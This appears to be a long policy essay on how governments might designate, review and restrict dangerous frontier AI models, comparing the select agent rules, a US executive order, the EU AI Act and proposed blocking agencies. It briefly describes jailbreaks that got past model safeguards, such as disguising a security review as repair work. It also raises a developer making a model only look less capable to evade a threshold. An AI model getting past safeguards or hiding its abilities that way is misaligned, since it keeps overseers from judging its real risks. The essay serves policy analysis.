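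If a researcher's work may have become dangerous at any point, the researcher must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers or institutions that fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose their current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The independent panel may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous.

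The 24-hour deadline fixes one fault in the EcoHealth condition. But the policy does not specify how much more transmissible an agent must become, so it has no equivalent of the one-log trigger. Virologists could disagree in good faith about whether a result counts, and one who guesses wrong could lose five years of funding. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, which could set numerical thresholds for particular kinds of experiment.

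Officials describe the policy as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach. Cobb (2026) also notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces oversight built around a limited set of pathogens. But the select agent list remains in force, so the United States now controls possession of the pathogens and toxins named on it, while regulating federally funded experiments according to their outcomes. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

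The policy leaves two large gaps. It binds only institutions that take federal money for life sciences, and its drafters acknowledge that a complete ban would need a new statute. It also does not prohibit purely computational research, such as building a model that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

### What listing has cost

A 2010 study by Dias and colleagues is the best attempt to measure the burden of the select agent rules on research. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that was not on the list. They then divided the number of papers by federal research funding. Morse gives the results, and the last column below is calculated from them.

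| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the unlisted bacterium, also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase in cost. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves a 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

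Even these adjusted figures probably overestimate how much the rules reduced research efficiency. Funding for biodefence research rose sharply after the 2001 attacks, and extra money usually produces fewer papers per dollar, especially if some of it pays for animal studies in high-security laboratories. *Klebsiella* is a poor control for these effects. Morse makes similar objections, but he helped lead the committee that designed the original rules, so he is not a neutral critic. The total number of papers on the listed agents rose after 2002, and new researchers entered the field, but many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. The study is therefore good evidence that research became less efficient, but weak evidence of how much of that loss the rules caused.

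Surveys provide more direct evidence. In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. But in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated.

Microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall surveyed colleagues around the country and documented 13 cases in which people had destroyed viral, bacterial or fungal strains, according to KUNC's *Curbs on pathogens pose dilemma for scientists* (2011). Imperiale said the survey could not show how common this was and might underestimate it. Morse points out that some collections may have lost their funding anyway, and that programme staff tried to place unwanted ones elsewhere. Still, such losses can be permanent, and old strains are sometimes valuable. Large influenza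 collections, for example, helped researchers understand the 2009 pandemic strain.

The benefits are even harder to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases but none of theft. Only one loss was confirmed, when a shipping company apparently destroyed a fungus sample by accident during one of 3,412 transfers. That is a good record, but it relies on laboratories reporting their own problems, and there are no comparable figures from before the rules. The list also does little to stop someone with microbiological training from isolating an agent that occurs in nature. It protects most against agents such as smallpox, which no longer circulates. A list of AI models would be similarly limited by the availability of open-weight models.

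### What a list of models could borrow

The select agent programme publishes its criteria and its list, but not which laboratories hold which agents. The statute exempts the names and locations of registered laboratories, their security measures and their theft reports from freedom of information requests. The threshold for covered frontier models, by contrast, is classified. A list of models could follow the biological example by publishing the abilities that matter for listing and keeping secret where the weights are and how the developer guards them.

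Sorting models into tiers would also be useful. The 2005 rules treated all select agents alike, which made research on the less dangerous ones needlessly difficult. A government that regulates models could begin with two tiers, requiring registration and incident reports for the lower tier and protection against insiders and foreign intelligence services for the upper. These duties suit the few companies that hold the weights, but applying them to every customer of a hosted service would be impractical.

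An exemption like the one for diagnostic laboratories could protect outside testers. Someone who discovers a dangerous ability while testing a model should not have to meet all the duties of a registered holder, provided they report the finding promptly and return or delete whatever they were given. Without such an exemption, testers might reasonably avoid looking for dangerous abilities.

A model could also be excluded on evidence, as a weakened strain can, but many models would struggle to meet the requirement that they not revert to a dangerous form. A model would resemble a weakened strain if its developer permanently removed its knowledge of virology and testers with full access failed to restore it through further training. Refusals that a downloader can train away would not qualify, and neither would filters on a hosted service. An official should count such filters as security, as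 the rules for Tier 1 do with the locks on a laboratory.

The main difficulty is that a list has to name stable things. Ebola virus mutates, but its 1997 entry still identifies the virus officials want to control. By contrast, one model name can cover versions with different tools and safeguards, so listing a model by name would cover some harmless versions and miss the same ability in next month's release. If the list were reviewed every four years, several generations of models would be released between reviews.

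The Newcastle disease entry is a better pattern, because it describes a measured property and applies to any strain that has it. For models, a cyber range with a fixed budget per run could replace the chicks. Developers could also have the same 24-hour deadline to report a model that completes a cyber range none of their earlier models could. GPT-6 Astra's result on Zero Energy would have triggered such a report. The report would start a review but would not by itself restrict the model.

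Even a well-specified test would have to be repeated more often for a model than for a virus. A strain that scored 0.3 in chicks last year will probably score about the same today if it has been kept frozen, but a model's score can rise even when its weights stay the same. A developer should therefore have to retest a model after further training, after any major change to its tools or safeguards, and after a fixed number of months even if nothing seems to have changed.

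## Who decides, on what proof and how fast

Congress has not said who should receive the report when a developer must report a dangerous result within 24 hours. Executive Order 14409 gives a central role to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, but developers take part voluntarily and the administration has not made most of the procedure public. The European Union's procedure is public, but it leads to testing duties, not secrecy or export limits. Several American proposals would create a legal power to stop a release.

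### The executive order as written

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. That phrase could refer to the threshold alone. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as also covering the designation of each model, in which case one official would both set the threshold and decide which models meet it.

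Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model scored. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not cross the threshold for being able to help someone make a pathogen.

The same section required officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners.

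Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. It does not rule out a licence requirement under other law, because section 5 leaves every agency's existing powers intact. The June order under export law therefore did not formally contradict the executive order, although a company reading the two documents ten days apart could reasonably have thought it did. Section 5 also says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of the order itself if officials designated it by mistake or held its model for 60 days instead of 30.

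### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework around 1 August. On 4 August they previewed it to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final text, so the companies that saw it were working largely from memory. Stan notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models it covers.

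The known details come from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios for an earlier *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The classified benchmark may supply the missing definition. If so, not everyone who needed it had received it by September, when one source said the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

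For a company that takes part, designation would restrict access to the model during the 30-day review. Employees would have only limited access, and the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from various parts of the administration would do the reviewing instead of a single office, which makes it hard to say who would answer for a mistake.

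The framework leaves out open-weight models and expressly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. On risk alone, they have a stronger case for inclusion than closed models, because nobody can recall published weights. A practical defence is that the strongest open models are Chinese and their developers would not volunteer. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. But that does not explain exempting an American company that is about to publish weights. Officials told the industry in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

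Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, disputes that the scheme is voluntary in practice, arguing that the June order serves as a threat to any company that declines. Its best evidence is GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that it was limiting the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI's announcement mentioned no threat, so the company may have agreed willingly. Still, a company that needs government approval to launch is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, although a licensing law would normally have to specify how to get one.

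### Designation under the EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

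Article 52 sets out the steps:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it.
2. The provider may argue in the notification that, exceptionally, its model does not pose systemic risks despite meeting the condition. The Commission rejects arguments that the provider has not substantiated well enough.
3. The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientists who must be independent of AI providers.
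4. A provider whose model the Commission has designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category. When it designates a model itself, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the amount of computing used, the kinds of input and output, benchmark and evaluation results, the model's reach in the EU market and the number of registered users. The law presumes a high impact on the market once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

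Most of these criteria measure size or popularity, so they identify important models better than dangerous ones. A little-used model that could break into hardened networks would qualify mainly on its evaluation results and degree of autonomy. The category is still suitable for the duties it triggers, because they are reasonable for any very large model and do limited damage if applied to a harmless one by mistake. A provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. Releasing the weights openly does not exempt a model with systemic risk, whereas the American framework exempts all open models.

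A six-month wait would be intolerable if designation took a model off the market. Leading developers now replace their models within months, so by the time a provider won its reassessment, few customers might still want the model.

### Proposals for a power to block

In June 2026, shortly before the order against his company, Amodei called for a stronger American law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to airliners, which need an independent technical check before they fly. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release based on the results, but only for those risks and with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

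The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) offers several forms this protection could take. The agency might have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing it. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act provisionally, but the measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold models of equivalent ability to the same standard, and a developer could get an expedited court hearing. The agency might also have to act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. The violations are missing reports; an evaluator who was unqualified, not independent, or given too little time or access; and a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the model as deployed poses a significant catastrophic risk.

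That last protection goes too far. Suppose the developer and its evaluator both conclude that a model is safe, and an intelligence agency then learns that a foreign service is using it to attack power companies. If the paperwork was in order, the agency would have no listed violation to act on until somebody redid the evaluation. The framework does address the risk that developers might shop for lenient evaluators. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random in high-stakes cases.

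OpenAI's federal proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, would create an evaluator that cannot block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The two companies therefore both support outside evaluation but disagree about what should happen when a model fails it.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to build an independent agency around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. It would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release, with validation by a third party and written findings. For a credible and acute threat, it would follow a faster procedure:

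1. The agency reviews the claim within 72 hours.
2. It issues a temporary order suited to what it found.
3. An independent party validates the finding.
4. The agency publishes or files a written determination within 30 days, and the order lapses if it misses the deadline.

Seventy-two hours is far too short to evaluate a model from scratch, but Rasser answers that the agency would only check one specific claim against results it already held from the pre-release review. That seems right for a case like Amazon's report. Officials heard about it on a Thursday evening, so the review would have ended on Sunday evening. In that time, a competent team with the report could have repeated the technique on Fable 5, tried it on a few other models, and begun to test whether it enabled anything worse. The procedure would work less well for a model that had skipped the pre-release review, because the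 agency would have no earlier results to check the claim against.

Rasser's sequence leaves the model unrestricted during the review, because the order comes only afterward. If most of the danger lies in the first days, the agency should be able to impose a hold when it opens the review. The hold would end automatically at 72 hours unless the review supported it. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June restriction, which lasted only 18 days, but Anthropic and its customers would have received reasons for the restriction, milder terms and a known end date.

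| | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act | Rasser's agency | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | NSA director | European Commission | Independent federal agency | Federal agency, perhaps only through a court |
| What starts the process | A developer volunteers a model | Notification by the provider, or the Commission's own decision | A planned release, or a credible acute threat | Required reports and outside evaluations |
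| Main time limits | Up to 30 days' access | Two weeks to notify, six months before reassessment | 30 days, or 72 hours in an emergency and then up to 30 days | Risk reports every six months, incident reports within 15 days |
| How the developer can answer | None stated | Rebuttal, reassessment, EU courts | Court review | Expedited court review |

Congress has begun to consider such powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The record in the states suggests that stronger versions may struggle to pass. CSIS's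 *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

The best argument for a classified threshold is the need to protect the test. If everyone knew which network a model had to cross, developers could train on similar ones, by accident or on purpose, and the score would be much less meaningful. The test might also contain real vulnerabilities or methods that American agencies use. According to a Semafor column, the government also gains a head start on offensive and defensive cyber techniques, which it would want to keep private anyway. Still, according to the same column, nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and secrecy does little for public confidence.

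The case for publication is that people can't follow or check a rule they haven't seen. In a September letter, 28 groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the president to release the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signers ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would favour those companies, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law.

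Officials could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing the rule and keeping the test items secret, as an examination board publishes its syllabus and pass mark but not its questions. A government could publish the abilities that count, the amount of computing and human help allowed, the success rate that triggers designation, and the procedure afterwards. It would keep secret the particular networks, the flaws in them and any comparison with its own tools. Developers would then know which tests to run and how rigorously, while attackers would learn almost nothing useful from a published criterion such as crossing a defended network without help.

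One objection to publishing the line is that a company could aim just below it. The rule has worked if the company makes its model less capable to stay under the line. But if the company only makes the model look less capable, officials need surprise tests and access to its own results, and they would need them even if the line were secret.

The administration has kept the framework secret, although the order classifies the benchmark and not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) defended this by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Withholding the framework may be lawful, but the official's reason for doing so isn't about security.

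Cleared outsiders can do some of the checking on the part that has to be secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend for money not on developers but on the Pentagon, which also oversees the NSA. They would probably catch technical mistakes, such as a badly configured test network, more readily than they would oppose a designation that the Pentagon wanted.

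The federation also wants the standards institute NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since none are currently public. The Center for American Progress warns that under secret rules, officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable. Criteria based on what an organization does, such as running a hospital network or a power grid, would be easy to publish without helping an attacker.

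### Models that never leave the company

The executive order's 30-day period is counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, so it never begins if a company plans no release, however capable the model is. In August, officials widened this gap slightly by encouraging companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing late versions gives more realistic results because the safeguards are nearly final, but by then employees may have used the model for months.

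The July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during one of OpenAI's tests, shows that a model can do harm before it is released. A review that began shortly before release would have come too late. According to the September Axios report, the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told Axios that unreleased models could be misused inside a company or leak to adversaries (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). She also warned that there will be pressure to finish tests quickly when they are tied to a release. She would instead have each company's most capable models assessed regularly, perhaps every quarter. Anthropic's proposed six-monthly risk reports would also cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones it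 sells.

The interval between reviews matters at the current pace of AI progress. If a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear at any time, it goes unreviewed for half the interval on average, which is about six weeks with quarterly reviews and three months with six-monthly ones. A developer should therefore also have to report between reviews when its own tests find a large jump in ability.

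In May, before the executive order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended reviewing developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities depend on the base model, the scaffolding and the computing power together. Developer reviews would help with internal models, since an inspector could ask a company what models it has and how it uses them. But they can't replace a decision about a particular model, because officials who want to restrict one version of Claude need to know what that version does.

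### Staff and money

According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. It has still completed more than 40 evaluations and has pre-deployment agreements with five leading developers. Rasser cites estimates of $84 million and $100 million a year for a properly equipped body.

A rough calculation suggests that the present staff would not be enough. If five developers each released a major model every two months, the agency would have 30 reviews a year. At 30 days each, two or three would be running at any time. Each would have about a dozen people, leaving nobody for emergencies, internal models or retests. Thirty days looks feasible for a team with early access, since SecureBio spent 18 days on GPT-6.2 Astra.

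If the agency has a short deadline and too few staff, it may approve whatever it hasn't had time to examine, or it may extend every hold because it can't rule out a danger. Rasser's rule that an order lapses when the agency misses a deadline prevents the extensions but makes approval without examination more likely. Congress would have to fund the agency well enough that it rarely misses deadlines.

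### When a rival brings the finding

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the June finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rasser describes this as a decision made in private, based on a competitor's private report, with no independent validation. Amazon does sell its own AI models, but it also stood to lose from a shutdown as Anthropic's investor and supplier, so an official could not judge from Amazon's interests whether the report was right.

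Officials should accept reports from rivals, who have the skill and the motive to find flaws that others miss. They should make the rival disclose its interests and hand over the prompts, settings and full transcripts, and then have someone else repeat the test. The accused developer should get the same material, but any dangerous details should go only to named staff. The EU's scientific panel is a useful filter because a rival that wanted the Commission to act on a qualified alert would first have to convince independent experts.

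Government bodies have interests too. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, so it may value early access to a powerful hacking model for its own work. That need not bias its test scores, but it gives the agency a reason to ask for models and to keep what it learns. The Pentagon was in a public quarrel with Anthropic months before June. Rasser's safeguards for a new agency include fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, cooling-off periods before staff join industry, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of fees from developers. Mandatory unclassified findings would probably help most, because people outside the agency could notice when it treats two similar models differently.

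### Burden of proof and appeal

The June order's presumption of denial in effect put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Rasser would place it on the government throughout. In the EU, a provider that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must show that the model is an exception, while the Commission must justify designating a model below that line. The EU's presumption is fair because it leads only to testing and reporting duties. Compute is such weak evidence of danger that it would be unfair to ban a model on the same presumption.

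A specific and credible report should be enough to justify a hold of up to 72 hours, even before anyone has repeated the test. To extend the hold, officials should have an independent reproduction of the result and a comparison with models that attackers can already use. To impose a restriction lasting months, they should have to show that the model more likely than not gives attackers serious help, and that the restriction would deny them that help. Lawyers call this last standard the preponderance of the evidence. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would be the wrong test, because officials would have to leave many dangerous models alone until someone had used them in an attack.

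In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration how it distinguishes between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the developer can repair, and an ability that creates unacceptable risk. They asked what notice a company gets, whether it can submit technical evidence, and how it can appeal. They also asked about changes to a model that officials request informally when an export control may follow. If a company agrees to such a request, a court has no order to review, as may have happened with OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6. A statute should therefore require officials to record requests as well as orders.

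Existing law gives courts few grounds for review. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech argued that the department had exceeded its powers when it sued on 23 June. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, which Rasser describes as central to the Supreme Court's February decision against the emergency tariffs. The department ended the restriction a week later. Courts often dismiss a case once the government has withdrawn the act in dispute, so an order that lasts a few weeks can easily escape review.

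A statute could require a judge to hear the government's case within a few days of any hold that goes beyond 72 hours. Some of the evidence would be classified. Under the select agent law, a judge can consider evidence that the affected person never sees, but in an AI case the company's engineers are often best able to spot a mistake. The statute should at least let a cleared lawyer and a cleared technical expert examine the evidence for the company.

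### A checklist for judging a determination

Lutnick's June letter named the models and the legal provisions, but would have left most of these questions unanswered. The questions apply equally to a developer's own decision, except for the two about legal powers and courts.

1. **Object.** Does the determination identify the version of the model, and say whether it concerns the weights, hosted access or particular outputs?
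2. **Finding.** Did testers find a new ability, or a failure of the safeguards over a known one?
3. **Criterion.** Which rule did the decision-maker apply, and was it in force before the result came in?
4. **Conditions.** Which tools, budget, number of attempts and safeguard settings produced the result?
5. **Reproduction.** Has someone with no stake in the outcome repeated it? If not, by what date will they?
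6. **Comparison.** Which other models took the same test, and can attackers get the same help from one that nobody can withdraw?
7. **Interests.** Who supplied the evidence, and what do they or the officials involved stand to gain?
8. **Reply.** When did the developer see the evidence, and where does the decision answer its objections?
9. **Power.** Which named official decided, and under which provision of law?
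10. **Reasons.** Is there a written explanation, with a public version that omits only what would help an attacker?
11. **Lapse.** On what date does the restriction end if nobody does anything?
12. **Review.** Which court can overturn it, and can that court rule before the date of lapse?

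## Choosing the restrictions and lifting them

Lutnick's June letter contained a single remedy, a licence requirement covering every foreign person, and no date on which it would end. Rasser would give the proposed review agency four remedies of increasing severity:

1. After a narrow jailbreak, the developer repairs the flaw and monitors use of the model.
2. If the model gives moderate uplift to people who misuse it, it stays on sale under conditions, with narrower access and fuller logs.
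3. If people can bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, the agency temporarily restricts the model while the developer makes repairs.
4. In an acute threat to national security, the agency issues an emergency order, reviews the classified evidence and brings in other departments.

Rasser doesn't define "narrow", "moderate" or "high-risk", so the list would not have settled the June dispute over how serious Amazon's finding was. The list also puts the danger of an ability, the weakness of the safeguards and the urgency of the case on one scale, although these vary independently. A narrow jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra could do more harm than moderate uplift from a weaker model. None of the four remedies covers a model that is safe to sell but would be dangerous if stolen.

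### Grading the finding

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that gives a jailbreak a level from 0 to 4. Assessors score the jailbreak on the four measures Anthropic announced in June and use the total to set the level. If the jailbreak lets attackers do no more than they could with the tools they already have, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

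If Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, the June finding would be at or near level 0. One favourable score could end the assessment, so someone other than the developer should assign that score.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, adds a useful measure, which is whether a jailbreak still works in a long conversation or a long task by an AI agent. A trick that gets one answer out of a model is much less useful to someone who has to cross a network in 32 steps. If officials withdrew a model every time somebody found a jailbreak, few models would stay on sale. CNAS reports that in April 2026, for example, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

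*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. Fable 5, by then back on sale with its new classifier, was one of two models that withstood every attack.

A rule could make Rasser's terms usable by tying them to what testers can observe. A jailbreak would count as narrow if it worked on only one kind of task. Uplift would count as moderate if users did clearly better with the tested model than with the best open-weight model but still needed expert help to finish a serious attack. An ability would count as grave if the model could carry out most of a serious attack itself.

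| Finding | Remedy | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow safeguard failure | Patch, and monitoring for the technique | A clean retest |
| Moderate uplift | Identity checks and logging for the risky functions | An open-weight model that gives the same help |
| Grave ability, weak safeguards | Temporary restriction of the risky functions, or of the whole service if the developer can't separate them | Clean retests by outsiders, or expiry |
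| Grave ability, whatever the safeguards | Protection of the weights against theft, and no publication | Open weights with the same ability, or expiry |

A restriction should cover as little of the model as the finding allows. Fable 5's filters already sent cyber questions to a weaker model. The June jailbreak disguised a security review as ordinary repair work, so Anthropic would have had to send all coding requests to the weaker model to be sure of stopping it. That would have inconvenienced programmers for a few days without affecting people who used the model for other work, such as law or translation.

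Identity checks can give defenders more access than they have now. Anthropic's filters block exploit writing and penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission. Anthropic expects to keep blocking both until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

### Protecting the weights

A seriously dangerous ability makes a model's weights worth stealing even if the public service has perfect safeguards, because a thief can run the model without those safeguards. Most discussions of how to protect weights use the five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND.

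| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* says only that the highest level could "plausibly" defeat such operations. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a June 2026 essay, put the leading developers at roughly SL3, which leaves them exposed to foreign intelligence services. According to *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by FAR.AI, some weights are still stored on researchers' own hardware as well as in data centres.

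Protection starts with keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. The operator can also cap outgoing data, which slows theft without customers noticing, because their answers are tiny compared with the weights. Suppose a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, or two terabytes in all. A group of chips serving customers might produce 10,000 tokens a second, which at four bytes per token is about 3.5 gigabytes of text a day. If the cap is twice that amount, a thief who takes over the group and uses all the spare capacity needs about 580 days to copy the weights out. A thief with a hundred such groups needs only about six days, so the operator also has to monitor the total across groups.

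A government can therefore order a developer to secure its weights without interrupting the service. OpenAI strengthened protection of GPT-6 Astra's weights in August 2026 and still released the model broadly. SL5 would be harder to combine with an ordinary service. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a site with strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Connectivity is limited and the software is fixed, so the design would probably suit a model that answers questions better than an agent that browses the web.

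Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that tighter security also slows a developer's research and product releases, while rivals that haven't tightened theirs carry on. These measures protect know-how poorly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on.

### Security as a national responsibility

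Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, 30 November) that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Brundage's point about incentives supports them. If hackers steal from a company and the public never finds out, the country is less safe but the company may lose no customers, so it will tend to spend less on security than would be best for the country.

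Companies may also be unable to secure their models alone. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes this argument about internal models, whose theft could strengthen China's military. A private firm has no intelligence service to warn it of an attack and can't check job applicants against classified records.

A government that helps to guard the weights may also gain influence over them, and after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic a developer could reasonably worry about that. RAND has outlined four arrangements that involve different amounts of state power:

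- standards that the government enforces on high-risk developers;
- government authorisation for developers that serve federal agencies;
- certification by an industry consortium;
- self-regulation, with government expertise and intelligence.

Enforced standards seem right for a model with a grave ability, because a developer could stay out of the other schemes. The required level has to be achievable, though. On the June estimate, no leading developer was close to SL5, so none could have complied immediately with a law requiring it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

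### What the June order cost

Krikorian, who is Mozilla's chief technology officer and wants access to the models, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in a single release of the browser. The June order took that model's successor away from defenders for two weeks or more. Axios reported that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, concluded that the order handicapped defenders without deterring attackers. It seems clear that the order hurt defenders, but none of these sources counts the attacks they would otherwise have stopped, so the size of the harm is unknown. CyberScoop expected the new filters to make defensive work with Fable 5 even harder after the order ended.

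Foreign employees lost access to models they had helped to build. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories as high as 70%. The share who lost access must have been smaller, because many immigrants are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Still, Anthropic had to repair its safeguards during those weeks, and a ban by nationality could easily have excluded people who understood them. Logs and individual screening would have addressed the risk of theft more directly.

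Most of the evidence about foreign customers concerns advertising. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promoted it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised Fugu Ultra as having frontier ability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to the American action. The marketing may well have been a response, but models can't be trained overnight, so the order can't have caused their development.

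OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models' share of its traffic reportedly rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. An 18-day order in June can't be the main cause of a rise over that period, and low prices explain much of it. OpenRouter's users also chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than a bank or a hospital would.

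The best evidence of harm to a particular customer is Legion LegalTech's statement to the court, which Rasser recounts, that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. Legion was suing, so it had a strong reason to stress its losses. Nobody has published figures for how many customers left Anthropic and stayed away. The competitors' slogans do show that those companies thought fear of another shutdown would win them business.

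### Rivals catch up, but repairs take time

One objection to any restriction is that rivals soon match the restricted ability. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the end of the June order showed how hard it is to sustain a restriction when comparable abilities are available elsewhere. But the reversal is weak evidence for this, because the letter that ended the order cited Anthropic's commitments.

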